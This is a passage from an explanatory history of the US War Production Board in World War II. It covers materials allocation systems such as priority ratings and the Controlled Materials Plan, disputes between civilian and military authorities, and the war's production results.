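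Thorpe's *The American Warfare State* lists war plants by site, and its entries for 1944 show the same mixture of converted and new plants within the car industry. It records Ford's plants at Hamilton, Milford and Troy in Ohio and at Memphis in Tennessee as converted, each with the note "smaller unit". It records the Fisher Body plant in Cleveland and the Budd plant in Philadelphia as new construction. These are only a few entries, but they fit the pattern in the planned contracts.

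No single ratio covers the whole economy, partly because a company could put new government-owned machines into an old building. In aircraft production, *The Army Air Forces in World War II* puts the government's share of the cost of expansion and conversion, including work by car companies, at almost 90 percent. Even a converted plant could depend heavily on public money. The limitation orders freed materials, workers and managers for old and new plants, but they would have achieved much less without government spending.

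### The complaint about 1941

Many people thought the car industry had converted too late. In May 1941 Paul Holden, an adviser to the Office of Production Management, complained that the defense program was benefiting far less than it should from the industry's production talent. In July Roosevelt told Knudsen that the country had to use a substantial part of its large durable-goods factories for defense.

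The dispute was over how much of a car plant could be converted. Early estimates ran from 15 to 50 percent, with the industry's own at the low end. Truman's Senate committee observed that the companies changed their minds only after the quotas had made car production impossible. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, told the committee that the companies had supplied inaccurate figures, though Wanek finds no direct evidence that they did so deliberately. They did have a motive, since car sales had risen from about 2 million in 1938 to 3.8 million in 1941, and defense work was riskier and its profits less certain.

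The carmakers replied that they had few war orders to convert to, and that cutting car production before the orders came would only put people out of work. Knudsen's staff shared the concern about unemployment. The best support for the first argument came from Major General Charles Harris, the Army's acting chief of ordnance, who had no obvious reason to make excuses for the carmakers. He complained that the government had changed its requirements for most items at least seven times in fifteen months, and wrote, as quoted by CSBA, that it was "impracticable to create production capacity without definite orders".

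By January 1942, the car companies already held about $4.5 billion of orders and planned to deliver only $2.5 billion of war goods that year, so a lack of orders cannot fully explain the delay. But the government offered them the next $5 billion only after Pearl Harbor. In *Industrial Mobilization*, Gropman blames both government and business, arguing that neither had been united about the danger or how to respond to it.

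Cutting car production earlier would have saved steel, rubber and nickel even if no car plant had converted sooner. It would have done less to speed up weapons production, because firms often ordered machine tools only after signing the main contract and then waited up to a year for delivery. To get weapons sooner, the government needed to settle its requirements and order the tools earlier.

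## How did the Board decide who got scarce materials?

The Board began with the priority ratings it had inherited from the Office of Production Management. In mid-1942 it began requiring most large metal users to apply to it directly for fixed quantities, under the Production Requirements Plan. From the spring of 1943 it used the Controlled Materials Plan, dividing steel, copper and aluminum among government agencies, most of which then divided their shares among their own contractors. Officials adopted each new system because the old one was breaking down.

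### Priority ratings

An Army or Navy officer gave a contract a priority rating when he placed it, using a list that ranked finished military items. The contractor could extend the rating to the parts and materials he needed, and his suppliers could extend it to theirs, down to the metal mill. According to the Office of Production Management, the contractor usually filled out the extension form and had an officer countersign it. Many civilian manufacturers applied for a rating on each purchase, and the Office handled several thousand of these applications a day. Military items, merchant ships and cutting tools were in the top class, A-1. Freight cars and fire engines came lower, and farm machinery and health supplies lower still.

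Ratings work as long as the top-rated orders use only part of the supply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copper mills can ship 100 tons a month and have 60 tons of A-1 orders and 70 tons of A-2 orders. They fill all the A-1 orders and 40 tons of the A-2 orders, and the remaining 30 tons of A-2 orders wait.

Now suppose the services place more contracts and A-1 orders rise to 140 tons. The A-2 buyers get nothing, and 40 tons of A-1 orders must wait. Since all A-1 orders rank equally, the mills fill them by order date, so copper for a tank needed next month may wait behind copper for a ship due in a year. Officials can create a higher rating, AA, for the 30 most urgent tons, but the same problem returns if AA orders also exceed 100 tons.

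The people who gave out ratings had good reason to cause this priority inflation. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) explain in *The Paradox of Planning* that an official who gave every contract the top rating could not be blamed if one ran late. An A-1 rating became little more than a "hunting license" for materials. Officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ratings, up to AAA.

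Even the atomic bomb project needed higher ratings over time to keep up with the "gradual inflation of priorities", according to the history by the Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization that ran the project. The project's general rating rose from AA-3 in July 1942 to AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 in July 1944. The project was officially the most urgent in the country, but its general rating stayed level with other war construction to avoid attracting attention. From September 1942, it could use AAA ratings for critical items.

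A rating also put no limit on quantity, so a buyer could order too much or too early. *Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's history of the war administration, describes shipyards holding steel they could not use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels. The Board also inherited separate allocation schemes for single materials such as copper and cork. These limited quantity, but a firm could still receive plenty of steel and no copper.

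The underlying problem was that the services wanted more than industry could produce. In January 1942 their production programs for the year totaled about $60 billion, while estimated capacity was about $40 billion. Ratings could determine which orders were filled first but could not reduce the total.

### The Production Requirements Plan

Under the Production Requirements Plan, each manufacturer reported its stocks, past consumption, rated orders and planned output once a quarter, and listed the scarce materials it needed. The Board then authorized the firm to buy a stated amount of each material and gave it a rating that covered only those purchases. Prime contractors, the firms that held contracts directly with the government, could therefore no longer create unlimited top-rated demand for raw materials. The Board could also add up the applications to compare total demand with supply.

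The plan began as a voluntary trial in late 1941. The Office of War Information reported that it became compulsory for most large metal users on 1 July 1942. *Full Tide of War* gives October instead, for about 10,000 of the larger war contractors. In July the Board was revising the application form for the fourth quarter, which may explain the later date.

On 2 November 1942 the Board announced a replacement for the plan. Time magazine wrote that the old plan had strangled "in its own red tape". The main trouble was the workload, since officials in Washington had to judge thousands of plants one at a time. Landon-Lane and Rockoff, drawing on an earlier study of wartime controls, report that the staff was too small, had too little time to organize, and faced opposition within the Board.

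The plan also made it hard to match the quantities of parts needed for a weapon, because a truck maker and its suppliers, for example, applied separately. If, hypothetically, the Board approved enough steel for the assembly plant to build 100 trucks, but only enough for its suppliers to make 90 sets of engines and 70 sets of axles, the Army would get 70 trucks and some steel would sit idle.

Large industrialists and the Army's supply command attacked the plan as unworkable. The services, which were competing with the Board for control of production, wanted to receive a share of each metal and distribute it themselves. Still, the plan exposed large excess stocks and gave the Board better information.

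### The Controlled Materials Plan

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who joined the Board from the Army and Navy Munitions Board in September 1942, designed the new system. He brought rival groups together behind locked doors, along with advisers who had flown over from Britain. The resulting plan combined British practice in allocating steel with a proposal by automotive engineers to issue warrants for materials, and it let the services manage their own shares, as they wanted. It took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and full effect on 1 July.

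The Board worked through claimant agencies, which submitted claims for metal on behalf of their programs. There were seven when the Board announced the plan and 13 in 1944, according to Krug. Four bought for direct military use: the Maritime Commission, the Aircraft Resources Control Office, and the War and Navy Departments. The Foreign Economic Administration and the Board's Canadian Division claimed metal for export. Six covered food, transportation, petroleum, housing, utilities and civilian needs. The last was the Board's Operations Vice Chairman, who claimed metal for the industry divisions.

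Each quarter the process ran roughly as follows:

1. Manufacturers prepared bills of materials, which listed how much of each metal went into one unit of a product. Subcontractors sent theirs to the prime contractors, who added their own and sent the total to the claimant agency.
2. Each agency worked out how much metal its whole program would need and submitted a claim.
3. The Board's Requirements Committee estimated the supply of steel, copper and aluminum for the coming quarter and divided it among the agencies.
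4. Each agency cut its program to fit its share. It then gave its prime contractors production schedules and allotments of metal, with a number that identified the program and the period.
5. Each contractor kept the allotment it needed for its own purchases and passed the rest down to its suppliers, who did the same.
6. The mills filled orders that carried allotment numbers and reported their shipments to the Board.

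In an invented example of the check at the mills, the Army allots a tank builder 1,000 tons of steel. The builder keeps 600 tons and gives 150 to a firm that makes tracks and 250 to a transmission maker, which keeps 200 and passes 50 to a gear shop. The four firms' orders at the mills come to 600, 150, 200 and 50 tons, or 1,000 in all, and none of them can increase that total by calling an order urgent.

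This ended priority inflation for the three metals. Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996) treats this as the revolutionary part of the plan, because once the Committee had divided the metal, ratings no longer affected deliveries and "all approved programs had equal validity."

The plan allotted metal for A products, such as tanks, down the chain of contracts. This did not suit B products, such as bolts, electric motors and pipe fittings, because their makers sold to thousands of customers, often in small lots, and could not easily trace their metal to one agency. The Board therefore gave those makers allotments directly.

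The Board also had to allot materials in the right shapes, since a shipyard short of steel plate cannot use rails instead. Its *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) therefore covered materials "only in the forms and shapes" on an official list. Gropman counts 13 categories of carbon steel, 10 of alloy steel and 21 of aluminum.

Because factories plan more than three months ahead, the Committee also made advance allotments for later quarters. A stable or growing program could get as much as it was currently receiving, while one likely to shrink might get half or three-quarters of that amount.

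### One quarter's steel

Carbon steel, the ordinary steel in ships, rails and machinery, shows how much the Committee had to cut. These are the figures for the fourth quarter of 1943, from Landon-Lane and Rockoff:

| Stage | Million short tons | Percent of estimated supply |
|---|---:|---:|
| Estimated supply | 15.376 | 100 |
| Claims by the agencies | 19.599 | 127 |
| Allotted to the agencies | 16.699 | 109 |
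| Passed on to prime contractors and other direct users | 15.890 | 103 |

The agencies asked for 4.2 million tons more than the mills were likely to make. Some of this was padding, because an agency that expected a cut had reason to ask for more than it needed. The Committee allotted about 85 percent of what they had claimed. (The economists' text gives the allotment as 16.898 million tons, but the figure in their table fits the 85 percent better.)

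Even after this cut, the Committee had promised 1.3 million tons more than the expected supply. It did so on purpose, because agencies and contractors never turned all their allotments into orders and the mills never shipped all the metal allotted. Officials called this slippage or attrition. In this quarter the agencies did not pass on about 800,000 tons, which still left allotments half a million tons above supply, so the Committee was counting on more slippage further down the chain.

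Krug gives several reasons why allotments went unused. An agency might find that a plant lacked the workers or machines to use its metal, or the military might change a program too late to move the allotment elsewhere. A contractor might neither use its full allotment nor pass on the surplus. If the Committee had allotted exactly the expected supply, some mill capacity would have stood idle. Allotting far too much would have given the mills more valid orders than they could fill, as had happened with ratings. Deciding how much to allot beyond the expected supply was the main problem in setting the totals for the first quarter of 1944.

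Landon-Lane and Rockoff see slippage as a sign that the metals were no longer very scarce. They compare an allotment to a ration ticket, which people are careless with only when they can do without it. This fits aluminum well. In the same quarter, the agencies passed on allotments equal to only 88 percent of the estimated supply, so something other than the metal was limiting production. The argument is weaker for steel, because flat-rolled carbon steel was so short at the start of 1944 that the Board set special plate quotas for the War Department, the Navy Department and the Maritime Commission.

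### Who got the metal in 1944

Krug estimated how the Board divided the controlled materials in 1944, the plan's first full calendar year:

| Material | Military (%) | Export (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Carbon steel | 55 | 10 | 35 |
| Alloy steel | 75 | 6 | 19 |
| Aluminum | 78 | 14 | 8 |
| Brass mill copper products | 83 | 7 | 10 |
| Wire mill copper products | 58 | 11 | 31 |
| Foundry copper products | 69 | 2 | 29 |

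The figures count metal by its final user, so a motor that the Board's industry divisions ordered for a warship counts as military. Without this adjustment, the military share of carbon steel would look smaller, because the Operations Vice Chairman and the Board's reserves together received 30 percent of the steel, and about half of that went into military or export goods.

Most of the materials in the "other" column kept railroads, farms, oil wells, power stations and factories running, and very little went to household goods. The Office of Civilian Requirements received less than 1.5 percent of the carbon steel.

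The shares changed with the war. In the second quarter, after cuts in several military programs, the Committee met all military and essential export claims in full and nearly all domestic claims. In the third quarter, supply fell because the armed forces were drafting workers from the mines and mills, and the Committee refused most requests to expand civilian programs. In September the services gave back more than 300,000 tons of steel from their fourth-quarter allotments, and the Board set up a reserve for civilian production. Then heavier fighting in Europe raised military demand. Manufacturers used very little of the reserve, and in December the Board froze most nonmilitary production at its fourth-quarter level.

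The Board could reverse course quickly because the allotment system was still in place. Officials had considered removing aluminum from the plan that summer, when it was plentiful, but left it in because military needs might change.

### Why three metals were enough to steer by

The Board could not plan every product, so it focused on steel, copper and aluminum, because nearly every weapon, vehicle and machine needed at least one of them. If the Army had steel for only 800 trucks instead of 1,000, it had no reason to order tires, glass or engines for the other 200, or to hire workers to build them. The Board expected that cutting metal allocations would reduce demand for most other things. *Full Tide of War* compares the three metals to a rudder.

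By allocating three metals, the Board could also choose between programs. In the first quarter of 1944, according to Krug, the Aircraft Resources Control Office received 64 percent of all aluminum shipments but less than 1 percent of the carbon steel. The Maritime Commission, which built cargo ships, received 16 percent of the carbon steel and almost no aluminum. The Committee could favor ships or planes by adjusting the supply of the metal each depended on, without deciding what happened inside any shipyard or aircraft plant.

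The Controlled Materials Plan left the details to the claimant agencies and their contractors, so Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe it as a retreat from central planning. The earlier Production Requirements Plan had covered many more materials, including many chemicals, and required the Board to decide each plant's share. The new plan needed fewer decisions in Washington but still required a lot of paperwork. At the end of 1943, 85 percent of the applications for steel accounted for only 10 percent of the tonnage. Simpler rules in 1944 cut applications under the plan from 210,000 a year to 120,000.

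The Board also had to trust the agencies to cut their programs when it cut their metal, but they did not always do so. For about two quarters, the aircraft office claimed more of certain aluminum shapes than it needed. It then received less than it had claimed and left its production schedule unchanged. The earlier study that the two economists cite calls this a "double set of books".

Clothing, paper, lumber and tires contained little or none of the three metals, so they needed separate controls. Priority ratings again caused problems with truck tires. The Army could forecast its replacement needs and order very early, while truck manufacturers had to wait for their contracts. When both had the same rating, the Army's earlier orders were filled first, even if the manufacturer needed the tires for new Army trucks. From the third quarter of 1944, the Board allotted tires by size group to each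 agency and told tire makers how much capacity to set aside. It made similar quarterly allocations for lumber and cotton cloth.

### Components

Even when a shipyard had its steel, it could not finish a ship without valves, pumps and motors. The new plan covered the metal in these components, but ratings still determined which customer got the finished parts. A manufacturer with more AA-1 orders than he could fill had to take them in the order they arrived. The Navy might receive electrical equipment for a ship a year from launching while the Army waited for parts it needed at once. In a 1943 article, the U.S. Naval Institute described the same conflict over valves for destroyer escorts and synthetic rubber plants. Even if each program had a perfect delivery schedule, both could need valves from the same factory at the same time.

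The Board responded with component scheduling, under Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Electric (not the Charles Wilson who ran General Motors). General Scheduling Order M-293, of 26 February 1943, sorted critical components into three groups. Makers of the least critical group had to report their capacity and orders. Makers of the next group, marked X, could deliver only on schedules the Board approved. For group Y, most of which was already scheduled, buyers needed the Board's permission to place an order, and the Board could choose the factory. The Board could also freeze a schedule so that a later order with a higher rating could not disrupt it, and move orders from overloaded plants to idle ones.

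In June 1943 the Board tried to go further by tracing components through the chain of contracts, much as it traced metal. Each supplier would learn which ship or tank its part was for and when the builder needed it. The Component Scheduling Plan began as a voluntary scheme for a few military programs and became compulsory in September. The paperwork made the system unworkable, so the following February the Board dropped its special category of components and simplified the tracing. Components were harder to trace than metal because there were far more kinds of them, and a particular valve, unlike a ton of steel plate, had to fit one design and arrive at one point in its assembly.

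Krug claimed that no major program had suffered undue delay for lack of materials or components since scheduling began, but he was judging his own agency, and his report includes evidence against the claim. By the second quarter of 1944, he wrote, labor and certain common components were limiting war production. Orders for castings and forgings were so confused later that year that the Board had to centralize control of them in November. For the most urgent programs, including landing craft and rockets, officials still used AAA ratings and special directives to divert parts from other customers. The frozen schedules hindered these diversions because the emergency orders could not override them.

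### Labor

The Board could not assign workers, as the gold mine order had shown. By 1944, labor shortages were holding back production even where metal was available. The Board generally tried to move work to places that had workers. It told military buyers to avoid new contracts in areas with labor shortages unless they could not get the goods elsewhere, and it put "labor clauses" in some of its own orders.

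Local Production Urgency Committees, led by the Board's representatives and including the military buyers, judged whether an area could take on more work. Their number rose from 10 at the beginning of 1944 to 123 a year later. In 1944 they rated the urgency of 27,500 plants and reviewed $7.7 billion of supply contracts, recommending approval of all but $29 million, or less than half of one percent. Buyers may have learned to avoid crowded areas before applying, but the committees can hardly have been strict about these contracts. They were tougher on new facilities, recommending against about a seventh of the value proposed.

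On 23 December 1944 the Board issued Priorities Regulation 26, which authorized using its priority and allocation powers to enforce employment ceilings set by the War Manpower Commission, the agency responsible for labor supply. A firm that kept more workers than its ceiling allowed could now lose its claim to materials. The Board still could not order those workers to move to a foundry or an ammunition plant that needed them.

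## Who was really in charge of war production?

Donald Nelson was formally in charge. Roosevelt told him "You can write your own ticket" when he offered him the job, according to American Heritage's *American Superweapon*, and Nelson drafted an order that put him in charge of all war procurement and production. In practice, the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission decided what to buy and from whom, while the War Production Board tried to limit their purchases to what industry could make. From May 1943, James F. Byrnes, a former Supreme Court justice with an office in the White House, settled the disputes between them.

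### Why the services kept the contracts

Executive Order 9024 allowed Nelson to take over military buying, but he never seriously considered it. He told Truman's Senate committee that he had been "overzealous" about leaving contracts with the services. *Defensive War*, the part of the Bureau of the Budget's history that covers most of 1942, gives two reasons. Nelson thought a new buying organization would slow production, which had already reached $2.2 billion a month. He also doubted that he could recruit the right men to award contracts without exposing them to heavy criticism, presumably because they would have come from the industries that wanted the work.

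Donald Nelson, the chairman of the War Production Board, sent some of his best purchasing staff to the armed services. On 10 March 1942 he also let the Army and Navy Munitions Board run the whole system of military priority ratings.

Congress appropriated almost $100 billion for the war in about six months, so money no longer limited the services and other buying agencies. They placed more than $100 billion of contracts in the first half of 1942, more than the entire economy had produced in its best previous year. Manufacturers signed even when their plants were full, because the prices were generous and the high priority ratings seemed to guarantee materials.

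Each buyer knew little about what the others needed. Locomotive plants switched to making tanks, and the Army's tank buyers did not know that the country needed locomotives more. The government paid for factories that it could not supply with workers or metal. In April the War Production Board began requiring its own approval for new plants, but it automatically approved any project the services had asked for. By December the 100 largest contractors had received 71 percent of all war contracts, while many small firms had idle machines.

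About a year after the Board began, Truman's committee blamed Nelson for many of his own troubles, saying he could have avoided them if he had "taken over all military procurement" (quoted in Gropman). The committee probably overstated what a new agency could have done in early 1942, when nobody had good figures for how much metal each weapon needed. Nelson's decision to let the services assign priority ratings is harder to defend. He already had that power, and the services used it so freely that the rating system broke down within months.

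### Dollar-a-year men

Many of the Board's officials came from business, including the "dollar-a-year men," executives whose companies kept paying their salaries while the government paid them a token dollar. Truman's committee criticized the practice in a report of 15 January 1942, the day before Roosevelt created the Board. An official who expected to return to his company had a reason to be lenient with its industry.

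Nelson told the committee on 28 January that he could not organize war production without these men. Few people outside industry knew how its factories worked, and the government needed people with that knowledge at once. But he accepted that no official could make a decision involving his own company, and that nobody could come straight from an industry to head the branch that regulated it.

The second rule weakened Nelson's defense. It kept industries from governing themselves, but it also meant that many branch heads knew little about the trade they supervised. They brought general business experience, but the Board had to get much of its detailed knowledge from more than 750 industry advisory committees. Committee members paid their own expenses and could only advise. Nelson's staff tried to include firms of every size, but small companies far from Washington were generally absent.

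The best evidence for the critics came from inside the Board. On 14 March 1942 Guthrie, an official who was himself a businessman, resigned over the slow conversion of industries including refrigerators, radios, carpets and nylon. The Planning Committee had reached similar conclusions, and its report went to every branch almost as an order. The Board then issued many limitation orders, and many of the executives who had favored business as usual left. Since the Board had the same legal powers before and after the resignation, the reluctance of its officials must explain part of the earlier delay.

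Labor had much less influence. Nelson attached labor advisers to the industry branches and later appointed two labor vice chairmen, but the union representatives felt they were "on the outside looking in". In Gropman's summary, the historian Paul Koistinen argues that Nelson should have been tougher with the industrialists and the military, and should have given labor and small business a real voice. Gropman finds wide agreement that Nelson should have been tougher with both groups, but little agreement about labor and small business.

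### The feasibility dispute

The main dispute of 1942 was whether the economy could produce what the military services had ordered. Nelson's Planning Committee, under the economist Robert Nathan, tried to answer this by comparing their programs with national income. Simon Kuznets, who had developed the country's national income estimates, led the committee's research.

The minutes that the War Production Board kept of the committee's first meeting, on 20 February 1942, contain the basic figures. The economy would produce $105 billion to $110 billion of income in 1942, of which about $40 billion could go to munitions and war construction. In 1943 the military share could rise to $60 billion out of about $125 billion. The plans of December 1941 had needed only $35 billion for 1942. Since then, larger programs for ships, Lend-Lease and new plants had raised the total to $47 billion. (The Bureau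 of the Budget's history gives $60 billion for January, probably because it counts more programs.)

Nelson at first aimed for the higher goal. After the committee warned him again in March, he took the problem to Roosevelt and insisted that the services revise their programs. The Army cut its supply program for 1942 from $62 billion in February to $38 billion in May, then raised it to $40 billion in September.

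In August Kuznets completed a fuller analysis. He found that the program was too large because the buying agencies had set their goals separately, without considering the limits on resources, and no single organization was responsible for the total. The committee wanted a high-ranking body of civilians and military officers to set goals that took account of strategy, production and social needs together.

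Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's Services of Supply, rejected these proposals. His command handled nearly all Army buying except aircraft. Schubert, in a short history for the U.S. Army Center of Military History, puts that buying at more than $68 billion over the war. Nathan wrote back that Somervell had failed to see the importance of either a feasible program or a body to set it.

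Somervell objected that changing the goals would mean recalculating the whole Army supply program. But he admitted that the 1942 goals would probably be met about three months late. Thomas Blaisdell, a member of the Planning Committee, pointed out that if the Army was planning for a delay, it had already conceded that the goals were too high.

The Board took up the dispute on 6 October. Two days later Kuznets gave the committee his figures for 1943:

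| Item | $ billion |
|---|---:|
| Goals for 1943, including work left over from 1942 | 97 |
| What the economy could produce | 75 |
| Aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies, if left uncut | 49 |
| Remaining capacity for everything else | 26 |
| Existing goals for everything else | 48 |

Everything else, including most of the ground Army's equipment, would therefore have to shrink by almost half. Kuznets also suggested a gentler method of keeping the goals but scheduling them to finish three months late. Spreading $97 billion evenly over 15 months would put about $78 billion in the first 12, close to his limit, without requiring the military to give up any program.

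The committee could check these dollar estimates against a report from Stacy May, the Board's director of statistics, that planned production would run 26 percent short of copper and 14 percent short of aluminum. May suggested that the committee stop pressing for a new joint body and ask for closer cooperation between the existing ones. This suggestion gave the Army much of what it wanted on that point.

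On 13 October the Board resolved that the program "cannot be achieved", and on 19 October Nelson wrote to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. He estimated 1943 capacity at about $75 billion, against stated military needs of $92 billion, or $97 billion with the 1942 backlog. He asked them which deliveries could move into 1944 with the least damage. Programs that Roosevelt had ordered personally, such as aircraft and escort vessels, would keep their place in the schedule.

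The services gave way, and in November the Army cut its 1942 program from $40 billion to $31 billion, roughly what it received that year. The services also began to fit their later programs to what industry could produce. Planners eventually reduced even the aircraft program, which Kuznets had left uncut. They raised the 1943 schedule as high as 109,000 planes and then lowered it to 86,000.

The Planning Committee's estimate for 1942 was $40 billion, and industry produced about 10 percent more. The services' goals were much further from what was possible. Nelson won the argument over the total but let the services choose what to cut. In February 1943 he moved the committee under Charles E. Wilson, his executive vice chairman, and its members resigned soon after their last meeting on 1 April.

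### The military's bids for control

Army planners had long believed that the military should direct the economy in wartime. Shortly before Roosevelt created the Board, the Secretaries of War and the Navy and the two military chiefs asked him for a new priorities committee that would have removed most of the civilians. On 15 May 1942 Somervell sent Nelson a plan to put the Board under the Joint Chiefs. Nelson refused, writing that he was responsible for "the battle for production" much as the military chiefs were responsible for the fighting.

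Personal contempt made the struggle worse. According to HistoryNet, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his under secretary, Robert Patterson, considered Nelson a lightweight, and Somervell saw civilian control of mobilization as a plot by "leftists to take over the country". Nelson accused War Department officials of planting false stories in the press that 1,500 munitions plants would have to close for lack of materials.

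The Army's better argument was that a chairman who could decide how much steel went to tanks and how much to ships would largely decide how the country fought. *Coordinating the War Agencies*, another chapter of the Bureau of the Budget's history, says he would have become "in effect, Commander in Chief". Board officials usually did not know the war plans, so they had trouble challenging a project that officers called a military necessity. The War Department, for example, went ahead with a costly oil pipeline and refinery in northwestern Canada without considering cheaper ways to meet the need.

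But the services did not have a settled strategy either. The Allies chose to invade North Africa only in the summer of 1942 and did not firmly commit to invading northern Europe until May 1943. For most of 1942, factories were making weapons for campaigns the Allies had not yet settled on, which weakened the case for letting officers overrule the Board on strategic grounds.

Late in 1942 the dispute moved to production schedules, which Nelson wanted Wilson to control. After Roosevelt announced a settlement, *Nelson Wins Authority* (1942), a Harvard Crimson news item, cited an unnamed source who said that Nelson had beaten the Army and Navy procurement officers. The victory was only partial, because the services soon regained influence through the Production Executive Committee, where their procurement chiefs sat under Wilson. The committee became the strongest body in the Board after February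 1943.

### The rubber and oil czars

Congress, the press and some industries wanted a separate official, or "czar", to have complete power over each critical shortage. Nelson opposed this because a czar for one commodity would take steel and machinery without regard to other programs.

Rubber was the most urgent case. Japan had cut off more than 90 percent of American crude rubber imports. Officials expected to have 631,000 long tons between July 1942 and January 1944 but to need 842,000 for essential uses, even without tires for private cars. Synthetic rubber had to fill the 211,000-ton gap, but the plants were unfinished and several agencies were quarreling over them.

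In July 1942 Congress passed a bill to create an independent rubber agency whose orders for materials would come before all others. Roosevelt vetoed it on 6 August, arguing that it would break up the unified control of priorities. A committee under Bernard Baruch, who had led American war production in the First World War, then recommended a single rubber director inside the Board. Nelson appointed William Jeffers, president of the Union Pacific Railroad, to the post.

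Jeffers could direct other agencies on rubber and decide who received it. He also wanted to allocate the scarce materials that rubber plants used, but Nelson refused. So Jeffers competed aggressively with the escort vessel and aviation fuel programs for valves and other parts.

Interior Secretary Harold Ickes had coordinated oil policy since May 1941, but he could only make recommendations. In August 1942 he asked Roosevelt for control over oil prices, transport and priorities. The agencies that held those powers objected, and the Bureau of the Budget spent four months negotiating a compromise. The order of 2 December 1942 made Ickes Petroleum Administrator and let him direct the oil industry, but the Board kept control of materials and the Office of Price Administration of prices. Ickes stayed outside the Board, partly because he did not get along with Nelson.

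The czars therefore got less power than their supporters wanted. They still weakened Nelson, because each of them could take a complaint to Congress, the press or the president. According to Gropman, Nelson had also let the War Manpower Commission become independent in April 1942, although Roosevelt had offered to place it under him. As a result, Nelson lost control over labor.

### The Office of War Mobilization

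By early 1943 Nelson had become "the much-abused referee of a free-for-all fight among agency heads", in the words of the Bureau of the Budget's history. Senators, including Truman, were demanding a stronger central authority, and Roosevelt was spending more time on strategy and diplomacy.

On 27 May 1943, Roosevelt signed *Executive Order 9347*, which created the Office of War Mobilization and made Byrnes its director. The order required Byrnes to develop unified programs for the country's resources, to "resolve and determine controversies" between the agencies involved in production and supply, and to issue directives that those agencies had to follow. Nelson became one of five officials who advised Byrnes.

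Nelson's decisions had also been formally final since January 1942, but Byrnes had Roosevelt's backing. When Byrnes took his previous post, as director of economic stabilization, Roosevelt had told him, "Your decision is my decision." Byrnes ordered each buying agency to set up a board to review its purchases, with a member from his office. The Army at first refused to show military data to civilians but gave in when Byrnes threatened to go to the president. The Navy resisted for months and wrote to Roosevelt directly, but he passed its memoranda to Byrnes to answer.

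Byrnes began with a staff of ten, while the Board had about 20,000. He needed so few because he left the agencies to run their own programs and mostly waited for them to bring him disputes. This made him more like a judge than the single production chief that many critics had demanded since 1940. Officials at the Board still worked out how much industry could make and allocated the metals, but their decisions were no longer final when another agency objected.

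### The fight over civilian production in 1944

War production peaked in November 1943, and Nelson wanted to let factories return to civilian goods as their war contracts ended. He had ordered a study of this process, called reconversion, the previous April. After the First World War, the government had handled the change badly and unemployment had risen. Truman agreed with Nelson, provided that the factories used only workers and materials the war did not need.

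The Army feared that civilian jobs would draw workers away from munitions plants and slow the war effort. The War Manpower Commission sided with the Army, since labor was by then the tightest limit on production. Many companies still tied to war work also opposed an early return to civilian production, because they did not want competitors to reach civilian customers first. Nelson's own officials were divided on the question.

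The Army had good reason to worry about labor in 1944, but mainly in places where war plants were short of workers. In areas without shortages, a ban on civilian work would have left people idle without producing more weapons. Nelson's opponents accused him and his supporters of being willing to prolong the war for the sake of business.

Nelson began reconversion slowly, and in the summer of 1944 Roosevelt sent him on a mission to China, mainly to get him out of Washington. Gropman concludes that the Army had forced Nelson out. Nelson's policy partly continued without him. In August Byrnes approved limited reconversion. His office slowed it sharply in December, during the German offensive in the Ardennes, and resumed it in March 1945. By then no agency made reconversion policy without clearing it with Byrnes's office, and none seriously challenged the office's decisions.

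## Did it work, and how much was the Board's doing?

American factories produced about seven times as many munitions in 1944 as in 1941, enough to equip the country's own forces and supply its allies. The War Production Board helped most by keeping scarce metal away from civilian goods. But public money, idle workers and guaranteed orders also raised output, and their effects are hard to separate from the Board's because they all worked at about the same time.

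### What industry produced

Weapon prices changed during the war, so Krug, the Board's last chairman, valued every year's munitions at August 1943 prices. A rise in his totals therefore reflects more weapons or more expensive types, not price increases.

| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Munitions ($ billion) | 8.5 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 |
| War construction ($ billion) | 4.9 | 12.7 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
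| War share of national output (%) | 11 | 33 | 44 | 43 |
| Combat munitions, United States ($ billion) | – | 20.5 | 39.5 | 43.5 |
| Combat munitions, other Allies ($ billion) | – | 24.0 | 30.0 | 31.0 |
| Combat munitions, Axis ($ billion) | – | 25.3 | 29.0 | 27.0 |

Combat munitions, a narrower class, made up about 70 percent of the American total in 1944. That year the United States made about 43 percent of the combat munitions produced by both sides, and the Allies together made 2.8 times as much as the Axis. The table omits combat munitions for 1941 because Krug's figures for that year depend on rough assumptions about stocks.

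American factories built 96,359 aircraft in 1944, including 16,048 heavy bombers. The airframes of that year's aircraft weighed ten times as much in total as those of all the planes built in the 18 months to December 1941.

Even so, more items were late than on time during America's first 20 months in the war, and output came close to military requirements only in the last quarter of 1943. At the start of 1944 the services planned to receive $68.6 billion of munitions that year. Industry delivered about $7 billion less, partly because the services reduced their requirements.

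Gropman argues that American war production was not a "miracle", given the country's raw materials, skilled workforce and distance from enemy bombers. Raymond Goldsmith, an economist who had worked for the Board's Planning Committee, reached a similar view by comparing the major powers. At full mobilization, each country's munitions output was roughly what one would expect from the size and productivity of its prewar industrial workforce. He thought the United States could have made 10 to 20 percent more munitions with tighter controls on labor and civilian consumption.

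If Goldsmith was right, neither the Board nor American business achieved anything extraordinary by the standards of the time. But every country he compared had extensive government controls, so his comparison cannot show what an economy without them would have produced.

### Where the extra output came from

Krug also reports that national output, in 1939 prices, rose from $111 billion in 1941 to $135 billion in 1944. War output rose more, from $10 billion to $54 billion, because output for all other purposes fell from $101 billion to $81 billion. So about $24 billion of the $44 billion increase in war output came from a larger economy, and $20 billion came from producing less for other purposes. The split is approximate because many of the weapons made in 1944 had no 1939 price.

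Hiring unemployed workers explains part of the growth. Unemployment fell from about 5 million in 1941 to 840,000 in 1944. But the armed forces grew by almost 10 million over the same period, more than twice that drop, so factories had to find workers elsewhere. Women, teenagers and older people took jobs, and the average work week in manufacturing rose from 38 hours in 1940 to 45 in 1944. Employment in manufacturing, mining and construction was 19 percent higher in 1943 than in 1941, then fell as the draft continued. Hiring the unemployed therefore helped most early in the expansion, and by 1943 few were left to hire.

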